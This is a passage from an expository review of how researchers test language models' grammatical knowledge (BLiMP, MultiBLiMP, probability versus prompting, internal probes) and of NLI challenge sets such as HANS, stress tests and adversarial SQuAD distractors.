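Accuracy also varied with the words used. On simple agreement, the LSTM was always right for *is* and *are* but only 60% right for *swims*. The LSTM with grammar labels got every simple pair with *himself* and *themselves* right, but only 49% of those with *herself*. These gaps are hard to explain if the networks had learned a rule that applies to any verb or pronoun. The rarer words probably appeared too few times in training for the networks to learn them well.

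But scoring whole sentences may make the LSTM look worse than it was. When Marvin and Linzen plotted the probabilities word by word, the network typically gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, even in sentences with object relative clauses. It also gave *ever* a higher probability where the word was grammatical, but the other words in the ungrammatical sentence were probable enough to outweigh that difference.

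### Transformers, and the areas beyond agreement

BERT and GPT-2 are *transformers*, which, unlike LSTMs, can draw directly on any of the words they have been given. In Goldberg's 2019 tests, the smaller version of BERT scored 85% on agreement across a prepositional phrase and 89% across an object relative clause, about the same as people and far above the LSTM's 57% and 50%. But on sentences like *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, BERT scored 83% and the LSTM 99%.

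BERT can use the words after the verb, but that can't fully explain its improvement over the LSTM. GPT-2 can't use those words, and it did just as well as BERT on object relative clauses when Newman and colleagues used the original verbs. BERT also learned from nearly 40 times as many words as the LSTM, which could also explain the improvement, so these results don't show how much of it came from the new design.

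BLiMP made it possible to compare models' scores on agreement with their scores on other parts of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues tested GPT-2, an LSTM and a model based on word-sequence counts. GPT-2 scored just over 80% overall, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. The table gives scores for some areas of grammar, rounded to whole numbers.

| Area of BLiMP | Word-sequence counts | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
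|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns agreeing with nouns | 48% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Determiner and noun | 70% | 85% | 93% | 92% |
| Subject and verb | 60% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| Verbs and their objects | 72% | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Negative polarity items | 46% | 52% | 79% | 88% |
| Quantifiers | 54% | 65% | 71% | 87% |
| Questions ("islands") | 57% | 47% | 71% | 85% |

GPT-2 was within about two points of people, or ahead of them, on the three kinds of agreement, but roughly 10 to 15 points behind on the other four phenomena. This may be because almost every sentence visibly marks agreement, so training text is full of examples. The rules for islands concern questions that people avoid asking, and a model has to infer from their absence that *Which is John fixing bikes?* is wrong. The rules for quantifiers depend partly on meaning.

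### Word counts and simple rules

A model might pass these tests without learning grammar. The counting model tests this directly, because it can use only sequences of up to five words. It scored 50% on every long-distance agreement construction in Marvin and Linzen's set, so local word sequences aren't enough to find the right answers there. Even its 79% on simple agreement came partly from choosing the more frequent form of the verb when the subject and verb never occurred together in its training text.

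Other parts of the tests give weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge. On pairs where a negative polarity item follows a relative clause, such as *No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous*, counts of word sequences alone were enough to score 60%. The grammatical sentence contains sequences like *that the*, while the ungrammatical one contains the less common *that no*. On BLiMP's irregular verb forms, the counting model scored about 80% and GPT-2 about 84%, so GPT-2's score there is weak evidence that it learned anything beyond word frequency.

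Counts can also favor the wrong answer. On ellipsis, the counting model scored 37% and GPT-2 scored 87%. A high score on such pairs is more impressive than the same score where counts favor neither answer, because the model has to overcome misleading frequencies.

Simple baselines have cast the most doubt on test results from models trained on small amounts of text. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) reports that such baselines readily match language models trained on about as much data as a young child hears, which counts against treating a good score as proof that those models have learned grammar. The finding tells us less about models trained on far more text, which score much higher than the simple methods on long-distance agreement.

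### Recent scores, in English and 100 other languages

BLiMP is still in use, and progress on it has been fairly slow for models trained on limited text. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, closer to what a child encounters. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored about 86% on BLiMP. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note that only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children, and that such models may go through the same text many times, while a child hears each sentence once. In their view, models trained on realistic child-sized data generally remain below human level on grammar tests.

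Direct training on grammar still helps small models, as it did in 2016. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on about 0.8 billion tokens of BBC News. Some were trained on plain text, and others on the same text with brackets and labels from a parser marking the phrases in each sentence. With 100 million parameters, the plain-text model scored 70.8% on BLiMP, and the best model trained with marked phrases scored 83.6%. Making the models five times larger raised these scores only to 72.3% and 83.7%.

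The marked text is longer, so a model does more computation per sentence. Wang and colleagues tested whether this alone could explain the gain. A model that received the same brackets in shuffled positions scored 67.8%, and models with meaningless filler tokens scored 71% to 73%. The gain therefore came from the correct positions of the brackets.

The fullest recent comparison of much larger models is *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, by Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025). They tested 42 models, none newer than 2025, on 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Their program made each pair by taking a sentence from a treebank and changing the number, person or gender of the verb. The table groups languages by how common they are in a large collection of web text.

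| Model | Least common 60% of languages | Next 30% | Most common 10% | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, chat version | 73.1% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 85.8% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 82.7% |

English agreement in real sentences is nearly solved by this measure, although these scores can't be compared directly with BLiMP's, which cover many harder constructions. Models mostly score higher in languages with more training text. OLMo 2 has the best English score in the table but the lowest overall score.

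Very small models trained on a single language can do better than large multilingual ones. Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a series of such models, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text. Of the 70 languages Goldfish covers, it did significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 and significantly worse in 7. A large model's low score in a language therefore doesn't mean the language is too hard to learn from the available text.

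Attractors still reduced the margin by which the best models scored the correct sentence above the incorrect one, but distance alone between subject and verb did not. Models were also more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the right one was split into more pieces than the wrong one, a difference that has nothing to do with grammar.

Some of the models' apparent errors may be flaws in the test. Turkish, for example, often uses a singular verb with a plural subject, so changing a plural verb to a singular one doesn't produce an error. Jumelet and colleagues used treebank statistics to exclude such cases, but for 14 of the 101 languages they couldn't confirm any agreement rules at their chosen level of certainty. They spot-checked the pairs but could not afford to have people check every language, and they report no human scores. The lower scores for rare languages may therefore partly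 reflect problems with the test.

### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

All the scores so far come from probabilities. A more obvious method is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did this in *Systematic testing of three Language Models*, using English sentences with ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3. The models were often wrong, changed their answers when asked again, and tended to say yes. The researchers concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

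Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They arranged the same 80 sentences in minimal pairs and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. By this measure, the models were highly accurate, and the probabilities also reflected finer differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose a model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a grammatical sentence and 0.7 for its ungrammatical partner. It answers yes to both, so it gets 50% on the direct question, the same as a model that can't tell them apart. Comparing the two probabilities would score the pair as correct. The direct question tests both whether a model distinguishes the sentences and whether its cutoff between yes and no is in the right place.

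Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests its skill in talking about language, because the model has to connect the word "grammatical" with what it has learned from predicting text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared several kinds of questions with direct probability measurements. The questions generally gave worse results, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant grammatical rule.

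The other side reasonably objects to testing grammar with probabilities. Leivada and colleagues (2024), cited by Bazin and colleagues, argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, without seeing a nearly identical one beside it. Comparing pairs therefore holds models to a lower standard. (People also compared pairs in the experiments on Marvin and Linzen's set and BLiMP, so at least those human scores are comparable to the models'.) Katzir (2023) objects that a language model's training mixes what is grammatical with what is merely likely. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) recounts that he found cases where a model preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

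Defenders of minimal pairs accept part of this. Bazin and colleagues report that Hu and colleagues (2026) themselves regard a sentence's meaning as the main influence on its probability. If that is right, we can learn about a model's grammar from probabilities only when the two sentences in a pair mean almost the same thing.

The evidence favors probabilities as a way to find out what a model has learned from text. Direct questions are closer to the task for someone who wants a chatbot to correct an essay, and a model that approves most errors is no use to that person, however well it ranks pairs. The gap between the methods may also be specific to older models. According to Jumelet and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2025) found that results from direct questions depend strongly on a model's size and, for larger models, are better than results from probabilities. The further training that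 turns a language model into a chat assistant seems to hurt results from the probability method, since it lowered MultiBLiMP scores by about 3 points on average.

Companies generally don't release the full probabilities from their strongest commercial models, so researchers often have to question those models directly.

### Inside the models

Another approach to the dispute is to examine the values inside a model instead of its output. Linzen and colleagues had already tried this with the 50 units of their specially trained LSTM. In sentences beginning *The toys of the boy*, one unit tracked the grammatical number of *toys*. In *The toys that the boy*, it reset at *that* and switched to *boy*, whose number determines the next verb. In a longer sentence, *The houses that the man from the office across the street*, the effect of the reset faded and the network predicted the wrong verb form.

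Li and Kim looked for a more general signal in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. A model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers, or vector. They took the vectors at the final punctuation mark, subtracted the overall average, and calculated the mean for grammatical sentences (μ₁) and for ungrammatical ones (μ₀). The difference between the two means gives a direction:

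θ = μ₁ − μ₀

A new sentence with vector *x* counts as grammatical if θ · x is greater than zero. The method is deliberately simple, so that a good result can't come from a powerful classifier that learns grammar by itself.

They found the direction using example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It worked on 94% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the best model and on 13% in the smallest. It counted as working on a set if accuracy was at least 5 points higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was significant. That is a low bar, and accuracy on English averaged only about 67% in the five models with the strongest signal. Still, the examples and the test came from different sources, so the signal can't just be a quirk of BLiMP's templates.

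To answer Katzir's objection, Li and Kim recalculated the direction from grammatical sentences that the model found improbable and ungrammatical ones that it found probable. If the direction measured probability, it should have failed, but the largest average drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 points. Accuracy fell by about one point on average when they tested the direction on sentences that made no sense. These are good controls against the idea that the models contain only a measure of likelihood. But the study doesn't show that a model uses this direction when it produces text, because the researchers read the vectors without changing them.

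In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched each of seven models for the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of a BLiMP set. They then switched those units off and tested the model on other pairs from the same set. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen units. The effect ranged from 21 points in Gemma to less than 1 in DeepSeek.

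The units for subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other areas of grammar. This suggests that the models learn something more general about agreement than a separate pattern for each construction. In a control experiment, however, the team replaced nouns or verbs to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical, and the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Some of the shared units may therefore react to any unexpected word.

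In Gemma, agreement units also overlapped between languages, by 10% for English and Russian and 2% for English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with more similar grammar.

The two studies may both be right, though they seem to disagree about how general a model's grammar is. Li and Kim found a single direction that works across most areas of grammar in larger models, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit, in any model, that was among the most responsive 1% for all 67 sets. A direction can combine small contributions from thousands of units, none of which stands out, and a search for the most responsive units would miss it.

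## What does HANS test, and how did models do on it?

HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, tests whether a model uses sentence structure to decide if a premise implies a hypothesis. Grammar tests don't measure this, because a model can reliably prefer *the doctor visits* to *the doctor visit* and still ignore who visited whom when it labels NLI pairs.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models used three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. With each one, a model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise.

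| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise implies… | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
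| Constituent | any complete unit of its grammatical structure | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept. → The artist slept. |

The grammatical units in the last row, called constituents, are phrases and clauses. *The artist slept* is a constituent because it is a clause of its premise. *The lawyer danced* is not a constituent of *The senator near the lawyer danced*, because *the lawyer* is part of the phrase *near the lawyer* and the senator danced.

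### How the heuristics nest

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because every constituent is an unbroken run of words. The subsequence heuristic is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because every unbroken run uses only the premise's words. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore also fail on *The lawyer danced* and *The artist slept*. A model that follows only the constituent heuristic will fail on *The artist slept*, but the heuristic won't cause it to fail on the other two examples.

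McCoy and colleagues left the narrower cases out of the broader categories. In the lexical overlap examples, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence examples, it is not supposed to be a constituent of the premise. Otherwise, a model that used only the constituent heuristic could fail some of the lexical overlap examples, and the researchers would blame the wrong heuristic.

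One template seems to break this rule. It pairs the premise *The senators paid in the office danced* with the hypothesis *The senators paid in the office*. The premise means that the senators who were paid in the office danced, so the hypothesis repeats the premise's whole subject. That subject is a constituent, although it's a noun phrase and not a clause.

The categories only partly separate the heuristics. If a model fails in all three categories, we can't tell whether it uses all three heuristics or only lexical overlap, which is enough to produce all the errors.

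### A pilot with 88 pairs

*Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018) had already tested the subsequence heuristic on one construction. After verbs like *believed* and *heard*, a noun can be the verb's object or the subject of a new clause. *The Knights believed the story was awful* doesn't imply *The Knights believed the story*, and it suggests the opposite.

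They generated 200 such pairs from words and word combinations that occurred in MNLI, and had three crowdworkers check each one. They kept the 88 pairs for which at least two workers agreed that the example made sense and that the premise did not imply the hypothesis. Five LSTM-based models scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI but got between 3% and 24% of these pairs right.

Most of the few correct answers came from pairs with a negation word only in the premise, such as *They heard the tapes are of no importance* and *They heard the tapes*. The negation isn't why the second sentence doesn't follow. When the researchers removed all the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, so the models had mostly been using a second shortcut, based on negation, that happened to give the right answer.

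### Building the full set

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template:

3 heuristics × 10 templates × 1,000 examples = 30,000 examples

Half of these are entailments and half are non-entailments. One of the subsequence templates is:

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V. (non-entailment)

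N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb, so the template produces pairs like *The lawyer by the actor ran* and *The actor ran*. Some templates have several versions, so that a phrase may, for instance, describe the subject in one and the object in another.

The HANS templates needed words that would still make sense when subject and object were swapped. If a template turned *The student read the book* into *The book read the student*, a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read, the same weakness that hypothesis-only classifiers exposed in SNLI and MNLI. The researchers therefore started from a vocabulary by Ettinger and colleagues (2018) in which every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb, and as the object of every verb that takes one. This is why so many HANS sentences are about doctors, lawyers, actors and senators who see, advise and recommend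 one another. When a template needed other words, the team chose them by hand.

The researchers also wanted to avoid testing models on uses of verbs that were rare in their training data. To label *The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer* correctly, a model has to have learned that a whole clause can follow *believed*. It would be unfair to expect this of a model that had seen *believed* only in sentences like *I believed the man*. The researchers therefore used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each of the relevant patterns.

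### Two labels instead of three

MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, *The actor was helped by the judge* and *The actor helped the judge* are neutral because the two may have helped each other. But someone who says the first sentence usually suggests that the help went one way, so a crowdworker might reasonably choose contradiction.

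The tested models still choose among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. They could instead have added the probabilities of those two labels, which can change the answer. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the highest single label is entailment, but adding the other two gives non-entailment 0.60. The two methods always agree when one label has more than half the probability, and this was nearly always so for the models they tested. They also tried training the models on data with neutral and contradiction already merged, and the results were similar.

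### Why one overall score is misleading

The hypotheses in HANS all repeat words from their premises, so a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" every time. It gets all 15,000 entailments right and all 15,000 non-entailments wrong:

(15,000 + 0) / 30,000 = 50%

Several very different strategies also score 50%:

| Strategy | Entailment | Non-entailment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
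| Always answer "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answer "neutral" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guess evenly between the two HANS labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guess evenly among the three MNLI labels | 33% | 67% | 50% |

An overall score of 50% can therefore mean that a model is guessing or that it is always applying the wrong rule. Only separate scores for the two labels can distinguish these cases. The last row also shows that merging the labels makes non-entailments a little easier, because two of a model's three possible answers count as correct. A score near zero on non-entailments is very unlikely to come from guessing.

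A high score on the entailment examples alone doesn't mean much either, because a model that follows the heuristics would get all of them right. HANS includes them to detect models that have only learned to label sentence pairs "non-entailment" whenever the two sentences share their words.

### Four models trained on MNLI

McCoy and colleagues tested four models. Three of them represent sentences in ways that roughly correspond to the three heuristics:

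- DA, the Decomposable Attention model, matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and has no information about their order.
- ESIM is based on an LSTM and reads each sentence as a sequence of words.
- SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse of the sentence, which it receives as part of its input.
- BERT, the fourth model, is the smaller version, fine-tuned on MNLI.

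All four models failed in all three categories, not just where one might expect them to (the lexical overlap heuristic for DA, the subsequence heuristic for ESIM and the constituent heuristic for SPINN). The table gives their accuracy on MNLI and on each part of HANS, where E stands for entailment and N for non-entailment.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap, E | Subsequence, E | Constituent, E | Lexical overlap, N | Subsequence, N | Constituent, N |
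|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Every entailment score is above 90%, and nine of the twelve non-entailment scores are below 10%. The six HANS scores in each row average about 50% for DA and ESIM, 51% for SPINN and 55% for BERT. BERT's average is slightly above chance, but it hides a large gap, since BERT labeled about 97% of the entailments correctly and only 12% of the non-entailments.

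Answering "entailment" every time gets only about 35% on MNLI, so none of the models could have reached its MNLI score that way. They must treat pairs like those in HANS differently from most MNLI pairs. Such pairs are rare in MNLI. Williams and colleagues found that only 170 of its hypotheses, or 0.9%, were just the premise with some words deleted, so a model could get all of these wrong and lose less than one percentage point.

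DA could not have passed, because it doesn't receive word order. *The actor was advised by the lawyer* and *The lawyer was advised by the actor* contain the same words, so DA has to give both the same label when the hypothesis is *The actor advised the lawyer*. ESIM does receive word order, but its results were almost identical to DA's, so it doesn't seem to have used the order on these pairs.

SPINN's results are more surprising because it got only 6% of the subsequence non-entailments right, even though the parses it received were generally correct and it didn't have to work out sentence structure itself. That was still the best subsequence score of the four models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the parse helped because a run of words like *the lawyer danced* never forms a unit in SPINN's input. SPINN was also the least accurate model on the constituent entailments, at 93%, which fits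 their view that it was less inclined than the others to assume that a premise implies its constituents.

BERT did worse on subsequence non-entailments (4%) than on constituent ones (16%), although the constituent heuristic is the narrower of the two. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sentences they chose for the subsequence category may be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad heuristic and have learned some exceptions to it. Results for single templates give some support to the second explanation.

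### What BERT got right

The five pairs of templates for the constituent heuristic are the easiest to interpret. The sentences in each pair have much the same structure, and the label depends on one word, such as *because* or *unless*.

| Entailment | BERT | Non-entailment | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | 100% | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 49% |
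| The president remembered that the actors performed. → The actors performed. | 99% | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. → The lawyers advised the manager. | 100% | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
| The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors. → The judge supported the doctors. | 100% | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
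| Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced. → The judges danced. | 100% | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0% |

The 49% in the first row covers clauses after *if* and similar words. BERT never rejected clauses after *because* but rejected about half of those after *if* or *unless*, so it must have learned something about the difference between these words. But given *If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced*, BERT often rejected *The doctor resigned* and always accepted *The lawyer danced*. If it had learned what *if* does to a sentence, it should have rejected both. Perhaps it had only learned that a clause directly after *if* may not be true.

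BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments varied just as widely:

- 39% with conjunctions (*The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists* → *The presidents saw the tourists*)
- 25% with prepositional phrases (*The judge behind the manager saw the doctors* → *The doctors saw the manager*)
- 18% with relative clauses (*The actors called the banker who the tourists saw* → *The banker called the tourists*)
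- 0% with passives (*The senators were helped by the managers* → *The senators helped the managers*)
- 0% when subject and object change places (*The senators mentioned the artist* → *The artist mentioned the senators*)

BERT's score on conjunctions somewhat overstates how well it handled them. It correctly answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the non-entailed pairs with conjunctions, but it also gave that answer for 23% of the entailed pairs, such as *The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors* and *The secretaries saw the actors*. Some of its correct answers probably came from a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" when a sentence had two nouns joined by *and*.

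Passives show why high entailment scores alone are poor evidence that a model has mastered a construction. BERT got 100% of the entailed passives right, but it also labeled every hypothesis that reversed the roles as entailed. Given *The senators were helped by the managers*, BERT would label both *The managers helped the senators* and *The senators helped the managers* as entailed.

The failure on swapped subjects and objects is the most striking because the sentences are so simple. BERT had done well in Goldberg's agreement tests, where a model has to identify the subject of a verb. But the 0% comes from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that later runs scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on these pairs. The scores for single templates are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern across both labels.

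HANS measures only a model's answers, so McCoy and colleagues conclude only that the models behaved as they would if they had adopted the heuristics. A different kind of experiment supports their conclusion. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model make small edits to NLI examples, removing one surface pattern at a time while preserving the relationship between the two sentences. If a classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern then falls, the classifier had been relying on the pattern. Nine of the ten patterns tested on BERT passed this test, and the method recovered BERT's known reliance on lexical overlap and negation. The evidence depends on a second language model's judgment that each edit preserved the relationship.

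### Are the examples too hard for people?

If people also failed on HANS, we could learn little from the low scores about what is wrong with the models. McCoy and colleagues therefore collected human judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and from three linguists who had not heard of the project. The crowdworkers were right 76% of the time on average and the linguists 97%. The linguists' score is good evidence that the labels are correct, though each linguist judged only one example from each of 114 categories.

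Each crowdworker judged 57 examples and ten easy control pairs. In five of the controls, the two sentences were identical, and in the other five, the hypothesis negated the premise, as in *The doctor saw the lawyer* and *The doctor did not see the lawyer*. The researchers excluded everyone who got even one control wrong, which removed 105 of the 200 participants. The participants they kept spent 8.9 seconds on each example, compared with 4.2 seconds for those they excluded.

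People averaged only 76% accuracy on HANS, even after this screening. McCoy and colleagues conclude that HANS is harder for people than MNLI, for which *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a human score of 92%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Nangia and Bowman recruited workers on a different platform, gave them 20 practice examples and took the majority vote of five people, whereas the HANS figure is an average over individuals. A closer match is the 88.7% agreement of individual MNLI annotators with the majority label, although each annotator's own vote helped decide that majority. HANS still looks harder by this measure, even though it has only two labels.

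More importantly, the crowdworkers made errors at nearly the same rate on both labels. They were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments. Someone who used the heuristics would make errors almost only on the non-entailments. For example, a person who followed them on a third of the pairs and answered the rest correctly would score 100% on entailments and 67% on non-entailments. BERT scored about 85 points higher on entailments than on non-entailments, while the crowdworkers scored 2 points lower. The crowdworkers' errors look more like the result of haste or confusing sentences than of the heuristics that the models seem to follow.

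The screening can't explain this balance, because a person who used the lexical overlap heuristic would have passed all ten control questions. The identical pairs are entailments, and the negated hypotheses contain words that the premise lacks.

People could still follow a heuristic on a few templates without it showing in an average over all of them. McCoy and colleagues took several of their subsequence templates from research on sentences that mislead human readers. In an experiment by Christianson and colleagues (2001), participants read *As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic*, and some answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin.

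## What other shortcuts have challenge sets exposed?

HANS covers three heuristics in NLI. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers built challenge sets for other shortcuts, both in NLI and in tasks such as answering questions about a text. They tested leading models of those years, so the scores don't describe current systems.

### Adding phrases that change nothing

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began by reading 100 MNLI pairs that a leading model had mislabeled. In 29% of them, the model seemed to have been misled by how many words the two sentences shared. It tended to answer "entailment" when they shared many and "neutral" when they shared few. In another 13%, a word such as *no* or *not* seemed to have led it to answer "contradiction".

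To test these suspicions on many more examples, the team added phrases that are always true and so can't change the right label. If a premise implies *The country's history has been turbulent*, it also implies *The country's history has been turbulent and true is true*. A program altered every pair in the MNLI development data in three ways:

- It added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, so that a smaller share of its words also occurred in the premise.
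- It added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, to supply a negation word.
- It added "and true is true" to the premise five times, to see whether a long premise would distract the model.

The model whose mistakes the team had read scored 74.2% on the original matched pairs, but 47.2%, 39.5% and 48.2% on the three altered versions. InferSent fell from 70.3% to 50.0%, 46.8% and 58.7%. People did much better, with labels that agreed with the intended ones 91% of the time on the first altered version and 85% on the third.

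Both models did worst on the version with *not*, but the negation shortcut, which the test was meant to catch, doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. A model that takes *not* as a sign of contradiction should have answered "contradiction" more often, and Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The models answered "neutral" more often instead, probably because the added phrase contained several words that the premise lacked.

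Another of their tests replaced a word with its opposite, as in *I love the Cinderella story* and *I hate the Cinderella story*. Six models scored between 6% and 36% on the matched part. On average, 86% of the models' errors were the answer "entailment", which the lexical overlap heuristic would produce. Some of the labels are doubtful, though. When three people checked 100 of these pairs, at least two of them agreed on "contradiction" for only 86.

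### Replacing one word

A model might also label two similar sentences "entailment" without knowing how the words that differ are related. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tested this with premises from SNLI's training data. A program replaced one word or short phrase in each premise to make the hypothesis, and three crowdworkers checked each pair. For example, *The man is holding a saxophone* contradicts *The man is holding an electric guitar*, because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. All the new words occur in SNLI's training data, so the models had at least seen them before.

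ESIM's score fell from 87.9% on SNLI's own test to 65.6% on the new set, and the Decomposable Attention model's fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. The estimated human score rose from 87.7% to 94.1%.

ESIM's accuracy varied with the kind of word. It got 96% of the color pairs right, 25% of the country pairs and 3% of the planet pairs. It was right 40% of the time when the two words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, and 98.5% of the time when they had done so at least 100 times. ESIM therefore seems to have learned each pair of conflicting words separately.

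This is partly a lack of knowledge rather than a shortcut. KIM, a version of ESIM with added information from WordNet, a database of relations between words, scored 83.5%. But the original ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, where the answer is "entailment". It probably hadn't learned synonyms that much better than countries, so it was likely answering "entailment" by default when the sentences looked alike.

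The set also consists mostly of contradictions (7,164 of its 8,193 pairs), so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%, higher than any system in the study. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues recommend using the set only alongside the SNLI test.

### Adding a distracting sentence

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. A model could often find it by looking for a name or number of the right type near words from the question, without understanding the paragraph.

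To block this shortcut, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. They made these sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes some of the question's words. *What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?* becomes *What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?*
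2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here *Central Park*.
3. It combines the two into a statement: *The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.*
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

To answer one SQuAD question, a model must name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The accompanying paragraph identifies him as John Elway, and a leading model answered correctly. After the researchers added the sentence *Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV* to the paragraph, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

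The usual score for SQuAD is F1, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the right one. Sixteen published models averaged 75.4 on the original paragraphs and 36.4 with the added sentence. The lower figure is a worst case, because crowdworkers wrote up to five versions of each sentence and the researchers used the one that lowered the model's score most. The models averaged about 47 with a version picked at random. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a random version.

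Jia and Liang also found that when the new sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four models they studied most closely took the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so 27.3% of the time, so most of their errors were ordinary slips. The source of the models' wrong answers is stronger evidence for the suspected shortcut than the drop in their scores, which could have had other causes.

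In another experiment, the researchers let a program search for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would disrupt a particular model. The average score of the four models fell to 6.7. But the words found for one model disrupted the others much less, leaving them with scores between 25 and 61. The words therefore seem to reflect the quirks of one model more than a weakness that all four share.

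### Changing the order of the words

*Flights from New York to Florida* and *flights from Florida to New York* contain the same words but mean different things. A model that identifies paraphrases only by checking for shared words will get this pair wrong. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data, so these errors would barely lower the model's score. Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a collection of about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

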